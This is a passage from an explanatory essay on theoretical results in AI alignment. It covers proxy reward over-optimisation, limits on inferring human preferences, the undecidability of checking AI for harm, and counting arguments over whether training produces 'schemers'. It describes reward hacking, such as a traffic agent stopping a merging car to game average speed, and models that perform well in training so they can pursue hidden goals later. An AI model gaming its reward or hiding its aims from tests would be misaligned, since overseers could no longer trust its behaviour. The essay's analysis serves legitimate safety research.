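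Almost all of these pairs of rewards should be hackable, since two random rewards seldom rank all policies in the same order. So in about four fifths of cases, a bad pair of policies probably existed but optimisation did no measurable harm. The 19.3% includes every fall in true reward, however small. It is a frequency under a reference distribution that the researchers chose, not an estimate for rewards that people design or learn.

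The geometry explains why optimising a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. The visit counts of all policies fill a polyhedron, and reward is linear in those counts, so optimising it is a linear program. Suppose a robot spends a third of its time in the attic, a third in the kitchen and a third idle. An hour in the attic is worth 1, an hour in the kitchen 2 and an idle hour 0, but the proxy swaps the values of the attic and the kitchen. Training that follows the proxy's steepest slope first converts idle time into attic time, which raises both rewards. Once no idle time is left, it converts kitchen time into attic time, which raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

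| Stage of training | Attic | Kitchen | Idle | Proxy per hour | True reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| No idle time left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The true reward can fall only after training hits a side of the polyhedron and has to change direction. Each new side it hits is another chance for this to happen, so optimising harder is riskier. The risk is lower if the angle between the true reward and the imperfect one is small.

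Karwowski and colleagues use this to decide when to stop training. Their rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of change in visit counts falls below sin θ times its maximum. For this robot the angle is 60°, so the threshold is 87% of the maximum. The rate drops to 50% of the maximum when the idle time runs out, so training stops at the peak of the true reward.

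In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall. But it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against every true reward within the angle. If the robot's proxy had been correct, the robot would have lost a sixth of the achievable reward by stopping. If designers set θ too low, they lose the guarantee.

In an earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed proxies for more realistic simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and a video game. Optimising the proxies led to low true reward in five cases. In four of these, the true reward dropped suddenly as the agent's network grew. One proxy rewarded the average speed of cars instead of short commutes. Small networks learned to merge smoothly onto a motorway. Larger ones stopped the merging car on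 the slip road, which kept the other traffic moving fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

The researchers built these proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine isn't a general failure rate either. The proxy and true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, including some that ended badly. Such flaws may also be quite local. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue that correcting the proxy on a few transitions may be enough to restore optimal performance. On benchmarks from Pan and colleagues' study, they learned corrections from preferences between pairs of trajectories, which took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

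### Over-optimisation in language models

For language models, the true reward is hard to measure because human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the proxies. As optimisation continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

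Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

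Larger reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Greater capability therefore didn't make over-optimisation worse here, although it had in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

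If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of the gold score, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. It would have risen at a fixed fraction of the proxy score's rate, which would be one half if the errors varied as much as the gold score. Kwa and colleagues think the gold score most likely fell because the errors depend on true quality, though they don't rule out heavy tails in the reward models that Gao and colleagues used.

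Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold score, but not how far the score fell after the peak.

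The peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M, although log M without the square root did almost as well. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the preference labels. They haven't yet tested it with human preferences or with reinforcement learning.

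Aouad and colleagues also derive this pattern from a model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, no method can gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence. They conclude that developers should let K grow in step with log(pM). A smaller K wastes some of the information in the comparisons, while a larger one can't raise the limit any further and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%.

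## What do no-free-lunch and undecidability results rule out?

Designers who can't write down the true reward could try to infer it from how people behave. If they don't trust training to produce what they want, they could try to check the finished system before anyone uses it. Impossibility theorems show that neither plan can work in every possible case without assumptions, but they leave open methods that work for the people and programs designers actually deal with.

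### Averaging over every possible target

David Wolpert's 1996 *no-free-lunch theorem* is about programs that learn from labelled examples. Suppose a building has ten rooms, each either dusty or clean, and a robot has inspected seven of them. There are eight possibilities for the other three, and whatever the robot guesses, it gets an average of 1.5 rooms right across the eight. So if every possibility counts equally, a robot that predicts from the rooms it has seen does no better than one that guesses at random or predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states the general result that every learner is exactly 50% accurate on unseen cases, averaged uniformly over all problems with yes-or-no answers.

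Learning works anyway because the problems people care about are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. If dust collects near the entrance, a robot that expects neighbouring rooms to be alike will guess better than a coin flip. Wolpert's own account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), gives a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how well its assumptions match the distribution of targets. The 2023 paper argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks' inductive biases, their preferences among the models that fit the data, suit that structure. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) concludes that any procedure that learns only from data must have some such bias. The theorem is correct, but we can infer little from it about learning in practice because its uniform distribution over problems is so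 unlike the real one.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a related result about inferring what people want. It describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner represents everything rational or irrational about how the person pursues their goals.

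Suppose Ana smokes after every meal. At least three planners explain this equally well:

| Planner | Reward for smoking | Reward for not smoking | What Ana does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational (takes the action with the highest reward) | 1 | 0 | smokes |
| Anti-rational (takes the action with the lowest reward) | −1 | 0 | smokes |
| Indifferent (smokes whatever the rewards are) | 0 | 0 | smokes |

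Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that Ana usually acts sensibly but is addicted and would rather not smoke. An assistant that believed the first explanation would buy her cigarettes, and one that believed the second would hide them. Watching Ana for longer doesn't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the assistant knows her whole policy, and even then it can't tell which explanation is right.

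The *regret* of a policy is how far its total reward falls short of the best possible total. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because no policy can do well under both a reward function R and its negative, −R. Suppose the totals available under R range from −10 to 10, and the assistant's policy scores 4. Its regret is 6 under R and 14 under −R. The two regrets always add up to 20, so one must be at least 10. This is an existence claim about the rewards a person might have, some of which are very strange.

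### Why simplicity doesn't help

The usual way around no-free-lunch results is Occam's razor, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this isn't enough here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

A program can compute Ana's policy from the simplest planner and reward that fit her behaviour. A few more instructions turn that policy into any of the explanations in the table. For the rational one, the program assigns a reward of 1 to whatever Ana does and 0 to everything else. All three explanations are therefore at most a small number of bits more complex than the simplest one.

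The fourth explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong the addiction is and how it interacts with Ana's other habits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and leave it as a conjecture. If they are right and the extra detail takes 1,000 bits, a prior that halves with every bit favours each explanation in the table over the fourth by a factor of 2^1000.

Even if the fourth explanation were the simplest, reversing the signs of both its planner and its reward would give another explanation that fits just as well and is only slightly longer. If it were ten bits longer, the prior would favour the original by about 1,000 to 1. But the size and even the direction of this advantage depend on the programming language, and no observation of Ana's behaviour could change the odds.

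However, people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. In one experiment, people would pay more for goods when the last digits of their social security numbers were higher. This behaviour is compatible with a real desire to pay more when one's number is high, but we regard it as a bias because we assume that nobody wants that.

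A normative assumption doesn't have to be exactly right. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, so the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in reward. Suppose a habit also shifts the log-odds towards B by b. An assistant whose model omits the habit will underestimate A's advantage by b. If A is better by 1 and b is 0.2, the assistant infers an advantage of 0.8 and still chooses A. If b is 1.5, it infers −0.5, chooses B and loses 1 unit of reward. It chooses the wrong option only when A's true advantage is less than b, so it never loses more than b.

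In this example, the damage is limited by how wrong the assumption is. For longer tasks, the previous section bounds the loss from a slightly wrong reward, but the bound is useful only if the error is small for every state and action. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which a wrong model of human rewards led to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. They see more promise in a method that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit a systematically irrational agent.

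### No checker works for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use this to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program with two steps:

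1. Run T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. Harm someone.

The new program harms someone if and only if T halts on I. A perfect harm-checker could therefore decide whether any given program halts on a given input, which Turing showed is impossible.

The same reduction proves *Rice's theorem*, which covers any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have it and others don't. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the code itself, such as its length. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a "judge" function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. No program can decide, for every AI model, whether the judge would approve all of the model's outputs.

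As with the simplex method, the order of the quantifiers matters. Every checker fails on some program, but no single program defeats every checker. A given program either harms someone or doesn't, so either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" must be right about it. Knowing which is right requires a proof about that program. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements of this kind have no proof in a given formal system, but many others are easy to prove.

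The theorem also allows checkers that block some harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues call a system containable only if a control strategy stops it when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. A checker that blocks every program it can't verify as harmless would meet the first condition but not the second. The theorem rules out only a checker that meets both.

Alfonseca and colleagues consider verified, restricted programs but dismiss them. They argue that a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But a program written in such a language can still be easy to check, as a ten-line thermostat program is. Their stronger assumption is that a superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input. Even then, designers could limit how long it runs each one. If the whole program shut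 down for good when the first step above reached a limit of a million operations, simulating it for that long would show whether the second step ever happened.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes the bolder claim that any sufficiently expressive AI system "will display undecidable and irreducible behavior". This doesn't follow from the system's ability to run any program, because it may never run the ones that are hard to predict.

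### Settling cases one at a time

Alfonseca and colleagues use Turing machines, which are very simple idealised computers, to illustrate the difficulty. A *busy beaver* is the halting machine that writes the most symbols for a given number of internal states. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines would ever halt. They reasoned that a superintelligent machine would be even harder to inspect.

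An online collaboration has since settled all the five-state cases. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a computer-checked proof of whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. The collaboration wrote many specialised programs, each of which detects one type of endless behaviour and returns "unknown" otherwise (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025, *Turing machines deciders, part I*).

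No program can decide halting for Turing machines of every size, but the difficulty with the five-state machines came instead from finding proofs for the awkward cases. Finding such proofs gets harder quickly as states are added. The six-state record in 2016 was held by a machine that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before halting.

Unlike the busy beaver researchers, people who design AI systems can choose programs that are easy to prove things about. Melo and colleagues propose building AI by combining operations with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has L bits, one could in principle run the judge on all 2^L inputs. But for 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, that would take 40 trillion years at a billion inputs per second.

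A more practical proposal is to have the judge check each output as the system produces it, and to substitute a safe default for any it rejects. The combined system then passes the judge's check on every input, which takes one line to prove. However, the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and designers don't have a function that captures human values. The guarantee also covers only single outputs, so an agent that runs the network in a loop could still produce a series of outputs that are individually acceptable but harmful together.

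Melo and colleagues therefore want agents guaranteed to stop after a limited number of steps. The journal version of their paper is titled *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Guaranteed halting makes the question decidable, but they acknowledge that the agent may still turn out to be misaligned and that checking may take too much computation to be practical.

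### The reply that real systems are finite

Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that an exhaustive search could in principle certify any one finite system. He argues that a general AI may modify itself into a different configuration, so a useful certificate would have to cover every possible finite configuration. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

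This answer addresses a much harder question than the original. Someone who deploys a system needs a guarantee for that system and its successors, not for every finite computer that could exist. Suppose the hardware it can use has at most N bits of memory. Any code it writes for itself has to fit in those N bits, so all its future versions are states of one machine with at most 2^N states. If its environment is finite too, an exhaustive search could decide whether it ever does harm. If the system might take over more computers, N has to be larger, but the problem remains decidable as long as N has an upper limit.

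Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger case that verification can require too much computation. A memory of 1,000 bits has about 10^301 states, far too many to search. He also shows that verifying some properties of a fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. He notes that this is a worst-case result and that many properties may be much easier to verify.

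He also proves a theorem about verifiers that test a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs at each stage of its development. For any such verifier that approves systems with perfect test results, there is a sequence of systems that pass every test and misbehave on every other input. The theorem is a good reason not to treat tests as proofs, but it applies only to verifiers that judge by behaviour. A proof about the code can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, if a program's last step replaces any number above 100 with 100, a reader can see from that step alone that the program never outputs more than 100.

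Gumbau Mezquita concedes that whether a deployed system ever falls into such a gap is "an empirical question about that system's specific behaviour".

### Two claims that safe AI is impossible

Two papers from 2025 argue that safe AI is mathematically impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five arguments, including one that safe policies have *measure zero*. They would then take up no volume in the space of a network's parameters, so training would almost never find them.

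In the proof, each network has a safety margin and is safe if the margin is at least ε. Yao starts from a safe network and changes its parameters to reduce the margin until it falls below ε. He concludes that every safe network has unsafe networks arbitrarily close to it. But the proof also assumes that the margin varies continuously with the parameters. If ε is 0.01 and a network has a margin of 0.02, continuity implies that all sufficiently similar networks have margins above 0.01, so they are all safe and together fill a positive volume. Yao's premises therefore contradict his conclusion if even one network has a margin above ε.

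A separate theorem, that training paths miss the safe set, assumes as an axiom that this set is thin. One of Yao's simulations also fits poorly with the claim that the safe set has measure zero, though it uses a looser definition of safety. In that simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly drawn linear policies (0.372%) had less than a 1% probability of causing a hazard.

Even a set of measure zero may be easy to find. The function (w − 3)² has its minimum only at w = 3, a single point with measure zero, but gradient descent with a suitable step size gets arbitrarily close to it. Training is a search for particular points, not the typical path through the space that Yao's argument assumes.

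Another of the five arguments relies on counting functions. Four yes-or-no inputs have 16 combinations, so there are 65,536 possible functions with yes-or-no outputs. Yao assumes that exactly one of them is safe. If safety required a particular answer for each of only three dangerous combinations, one function in eight would be safe. Both counts give every function equal weight, as the no-free-lunch theorem does.

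Yao's result on verification is sounder. One can build a policy from a logical formula so that it is safe on every input only if the formula is always true. Checking policies of this kind is coNP-complete, so no efficient method can verify every policy unless P = NP. Like Klee and Minty's cube, this is a worst-case result, and it leaves open how hard it is to verify policies designed with verification in mind.

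The other paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025), argues that any network capable enough to be useful has catastrophic failures almost everywhere. Much of the argument depends on the word "catastrophic", which Yao applies to any point where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. A thermostat that turns on the heating at 19 degrees needs such a point to work.

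According to the central theorem, which is about a randomly chosen network, nearly all sufficiently large networks have these points almost everywhere. Yao derives this from Hassler Whitney's work on singularities, where "typical" has a topological meaning, as in the earlier result on Bayesian networks, and so implies nothing about probability. Training also doesn't choose networks at random. To cover trained networks, Yao argues that useful networks belong to a family that can approximate any continuous function, including very unstable ones. But this doesn't show that every network in the family is unstable, since the family also includes a network that outputs zero for every input.

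We can see from the paper's numbers that something has gone wrong. For a two-dimensional input, Yao calculates that a safe network can have a complexity of at most 0.000028, where complexity is something like the number of neurons or parameters. A network with one parameter is about 35,000 times over this limit, yet if it just outputs that parameter, its output never changes with the input.

Yao concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a failure in practice, though adversarial or unusual inputs can. This is well supported, but it is an existence claim about inputs, and people knew about adversarial inputs long before this paper.

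### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Language models *hallucinate* when they produce false or unfounded statements. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove two theorems about hallucination that seem to contradict each other.

The first strengthens a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues. For some assignment of correct answers to questions, every computable language model is wrong about infinitely many questions. To construct this assignment, we list all computable models and all possible questions. We choose a correct answer to the first question that differs from the first model's answer, a correct answer to the second that differs from the first two models' answers, and so on. There are infinitely many possible answers, so one is always left. Model 500 is then wrong about question 500 and every later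 question.

This is a strong existence claim, because a single set of correct answers makes every model hallucinate. But no program could compute those answers, and only one answer to each question counts as correct. If "I don't know" were always acceptable, a model that gave only that answer would never hallucinate.

The second theorem is that some training procedure makes the *probability* of a hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. This is compatible with the first theorem because an infinite set of questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose users ask question number i with probability 1/2^i, so half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, and so on. A model that has memorised the answers to the first 20 questions and gets all the others wrong will fail on infinitely many questions, but those questions make up only 1/2^20 of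 queries, or about one in a million.

| Answers memorised | Questions the model gets wrong | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | infinitely many | 0.8% |
| 20 | infinitely many | about 1 in a million |
| 30 | infinitely many | about 1 in a billion |

This holds whatever the probabilities are. No distribution can spread its probability evenly over infinitely many questions, so some finite set always accounts for 99%, or 99.9999%, of the total.

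Suzuki and colleagues use a training procedure that only memorises question-and-answer pairs. They assume that every answer in the training data is acceptable, and that the training questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as users' questions. In the example above, 700 training pairs have a better than 99% chance of including all of the first seven questions, which brings the probability of an error below 1%.

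The amount of data needed depends on the distribution of questions. To fix an amount in advance that works for every distribution, Suzuki and colleagues also need a limit on how often long inputs occur. They show that without such a limit, for any training procedure and any amount of data, there is a set of correct answers and a distribution of questions for which the model is wrong at least half the time on average. Their proof uses a version of the no-free-lunch theorem.

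Even with a limit on length, the amount of training data required is enormous. Suppose inputs use an alphabet of 27 characters and 99.5% of them are at most 20 characters long. Their formula requires more than 10^34 training pairs to guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence. They prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable for any method that assumes nothing about language. They don't think real language models need so much data, because language has structure that a model can use to answer questions it has never seen.

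Suzuki and colleagues conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the data or the algorithm must be responsible, and the theorem about infinitely many errors does not explain them. This seems right, but their positive result is also an existence claim, and it may be that nobody can assemble the combination of data and algorithm it requires. The result also assumes that users' questions resemble the training questions, which fails if someone deliberately looks for questions the model gets wrong.

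## Does training pick at random among the models that fit the data?

Many networks can fit the same training data, and some of them would behave dangerously once deployed. A *counting argument* infers from the large number of dangerous networks that training will probably produce one. This would follow if training were equally likely to produce any network that fits the data. Turning Krakovna and Kramar's majority of goals into a probability would require the same assumption. But training is much more likely to produce some networks than others, so how informative a count is depends on what is counted. Counting settings of the network's parameters would be most informative, but nobody yet knows how to do that for dangerous behaviour.

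### Two arguments for expecting schemers

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls an AI a "schemer" if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during each training episode. It could score well because it values those coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. These goals are all fairly specific, whereas a schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since a model with any of these goals might work out that scoring well now would let it pursue the goal later.

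The *strict counting argument*, as Carlsmith calls it, is that more of the possible models that get high reward are schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to select a schemer. This assumes that scheming would be a good strategy for most of these goals. The simpler worry that most goals are bad ignores selection. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but people still build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. The strict argument takes some account of selection, since it assumes that training will find a model with high reward and counts only the models that get it.

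Carlsmith hesitates to rely on this version, because it isn't clear why training would be equally likely to produce each of those models. Suppose Bob's city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If he picked a restaurant at random, the chance that he ate Mexican food is 1 in 11. If he chose the cuisine first and we don't know his tastes, the chance is closer to 1 in 2. The cleaning robot's six ways of disabling its off switch raised the same problem.

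Training can also outweigh an enormous majority. In a toy example of Carlsmith's, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to offset this, and a very large training run might have more than a million steps. In general,

P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) = (N₁/N₂) × (w₁/w₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of schemers and non-schemers that get high reward, and w₁ and w₂ are the average probabilities that training selects a particular one. If N₁/N₂ is 2^100 and w₁/w₂ is 1/2^110, training is about a thousand times less likely to produce a schemer than a non-schemer.

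But the extra steps help only if something in training favours non-schemers. If both kinds of model get exactly the same reward, only inductive bias can favour one over the other. Carlsmith thinks non-schemers may well have an advantage, because a schemer has to spend effort working out how to serve its long-term goal.

The *hazy counting argument* is more cautious. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so unless we have a good reason to think that training won't select one, we should take the possibility seriously. Many different goals could lead to scheming, so it doesn't depend on one odd motive, such as wanting the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. Carlsmith calls this argument unprincipled and informal but finds it more persuasive than the strict one. Overall, Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that standard methods would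 produce a schemer if used to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own situation.

### The same argument about addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would show that neural networks don't generalise. A network that generalises has to give the right answers to new questions, while one that has only memorised its training data can answer them in almost any way. There are therefore far more ways to memorise than to generalise, so a counting argument predicts that training will produce a network that only memorises.

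Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from pairs to sums, or about 10^430,100,828. The training set contained 992 problems. Fixing the answers to those leaves

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

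functions that fit the training data perfectly, of which only one is addition.

A function drawn at random from this set has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new problem right. Belrose and Pope report that the share of functions that get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to compute, but using logarithms gives about 1 in 10^185,000,000. Yet trained networks generalise to new addition problems. The counting argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

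Turner, whose power-seeking theorems also rely on counting goals, makes the same objection. These results undermine most of the strict argument. If training were anything like a uniform draw from the functions that fit the data, machine learning wouldn't work.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which gives every outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some. The principle works for the six faces of a die because people make dice to land on each face equally often, but it fails for the die's orientation in space, since dice almost never come to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope reject the principle altogether and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

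That figure needs its own support, because refuting one argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Belrose and Pope briefly offer two reasons. First, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could escape. Second, scheming requires chains of if-then reasoning, which they expect to be hard for a network to carry out internally. This reason is weaker for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

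### Functions, programs and parameters

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has made counting arguments for scheming, replied that counting functions is never sound and that one should instead count the programs or parameter settings that produce them. Many settings can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have the most settings that produce them.

In a simplified version of the addition example, suppose a network's parameters take up 100,000 bits and a rule for addition needs 2,000 of them. The other 98,000 bits can have any values without affecting the answers, so 2^98,000 settings add correctly. Memorising 992 sums takes about 14,200 bits, which leaves 85,800 bits to determine how the network answers new problems, so about 2^85,800 settings memorise. The settings that memorise compute a vast number of different functions, while those that add all compute the same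 one. But the settings that add outnumber those that memorise by a factor of about 2^12,200.

A count over settings can therefore predict generalisation, and the addition example doesn't refute this. But to argue for scheming this way, someone would have to count the settings that produce schemers, and Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to do this effectively. One of the essay's two authors added that the correct version would weight each setting by the distribution that training starts from. That version is no longer a counting argument, because it doesn't assume indifference.

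In a later discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, one participant argued that a count over programs would still favour schemers. Suppose a program contains the words "the goal is", followed by a slot. Leaving the slot to chance takes less information than writing "helpfulness" in it. If the slot has 20 bits and only one setting means helpfulness, chance will produce helpfulness about once in a million times and some other goal the rest of the time. Training wouldn't correct this, because a sufficiently capable model with almost any goal would give the right answers in training so that it could pursue that goal later.

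This argument requires a goal slot that can be filled independently of the rest of the network. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces one, since a mechanism that could pursue any goal would waste capacity on information irrelevant to its current goal. They regard goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour. Even an explicit internal score may not work like a goal. They imagine hospital software in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Given enough plans, the software would choose ones that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

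Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do explain a lot of human behaviour, such as buying a plane ticket because one wants to go to New York, and that AI systems might become goal-directed in the same way. The agents that Brown and Young trained in mazes had preferences coherent enough to look like goals, but these preferences resembled the training goal, which one would not expect if training had picked the agents' goals at random.

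### Memorisers are easier to catch

Carlsmith also replied that the hazy argument is more modest than the parody suggests. Before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been reasonable to take memorisation seriously, and we can't tell which goals networks acquire just from learning that they generalise. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he played golf. He evidently likes golf, but if the city also has a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, we might still reasonably guess that he ate Chinese food.

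Anyone who uses generalisation as evidence against scheming has to name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate because it would explain why networks generalise, but some people argue that schemers can have simpler goals than other models. Carlsmith is right that the addition example doesn't settle this. But "substantial weight" is a vague conclusion, and the hazy argument gives no way to choose between 2% and 50%.

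Another reply is that generalisation is partly the result of human selection. Researchers have spent decades looking for methods that generalise and have dropped those that didn't. When a model generalises badly today, its developers change the data or the training method and try again. Their success is good evidence about methods people have already refined, but weaker evidence about how a first attempt at something new will turn out.

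This kind of selection works only if developers can see the failure. They normally test a network on data held out of training, and a network that had only memorised 992 sums would get nearly all the held-out problems wrong. A schemer would get them right, because it is trying to pass. The record of machine learning is therefore much better evidence about failures that show up in tests than about those a model would hide.

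The counting argument still gives enough reason to look for schemers. Good performance in training doesn't rule out scheming, and if a wide range of goals would lead to scheming, a model could become a schemer without acquiring one particular unlikely goal. But the argument doesn't show how likely schemers are, because the number of goals determines only N₁/N₂ in the formula above, and w₁/w₂ remains unknown.

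### Bertrand's paradox

It is difficult to avoid the problem by finding a neutral way to weight the possibilities, as Bertrand's paradox, a standard puzzle in probability theory, shows. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord at random. The chord is longer than the triangle's sides exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre, but the probability of this depends on what "at random" means.

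| How to draw the chord | When it is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Join two random points on the circle | The second point falls on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| Choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord perpendicular to the radius there | The point is in the half of the radius nearest the centre | 1/2 |
| Choose a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | The point is in the inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

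Each method treats some quantity as uniformly distributed, and none is more neutral than the others. If a machine draws chords by joining random points on the circle, we can say the answer is 1/3, but only because we know how the machine works.

In a forum debate in May 2026, one participant used the paradox to argue that we can't estimate an AI's likely goals by spreading probability evenly over a space of goals. Another replied that the choice of measure hardly matters here, because friendly goals would have a tiny share under almost any measure unless someone deliberately built very specific information into it. For example, they argued, only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight settings that would make an enormous network superintelligent would also make it friendly.

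The first participant called this a counting argument about counting arguments and gave an example from biology. Of all possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs. Most would produce little more than blobs of brain tissue. Yet evolution readily produces legs, which someone reasoning only from the space of possible sequences would not have expected.

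A measure that contains no information about people probably gives friendly goals a tiny share, but it would give an equally tiny share to networks that can translate French. Developers train such networks all the time, because the training data supplies the specific information. A similar point came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay. One side held that, under any reasonable measure, most of the models that fit the training data would still generalise in ways we don't want. The other side asked why, in that case, developers had managed to build image classifiers, speech synthesis, and assistants that follow instructions in languages other than the one they were fine-tuned in. The answer may be that those skills are easier to test than motives, but then the argument depends on that difference and not on the measure.

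Rejecting indifference entirely also has a drawback. Carlsmith asks what Belrose and Pope would say about a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. With no other evidence, it seems sensible to give each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, although nobody designed the town to work like a die. In the forum debate, someone asked whether we should give even odds to a superintelligent AI spending its time on some arbitrary, absurd project. The critic of counting arguments said no, but preferred not to give a probability. Both sides eventually agreed that counts provide some evidence, and the critic added that this evidence is weaker the further the counting is from how training works.

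### Bad networks close to good ones

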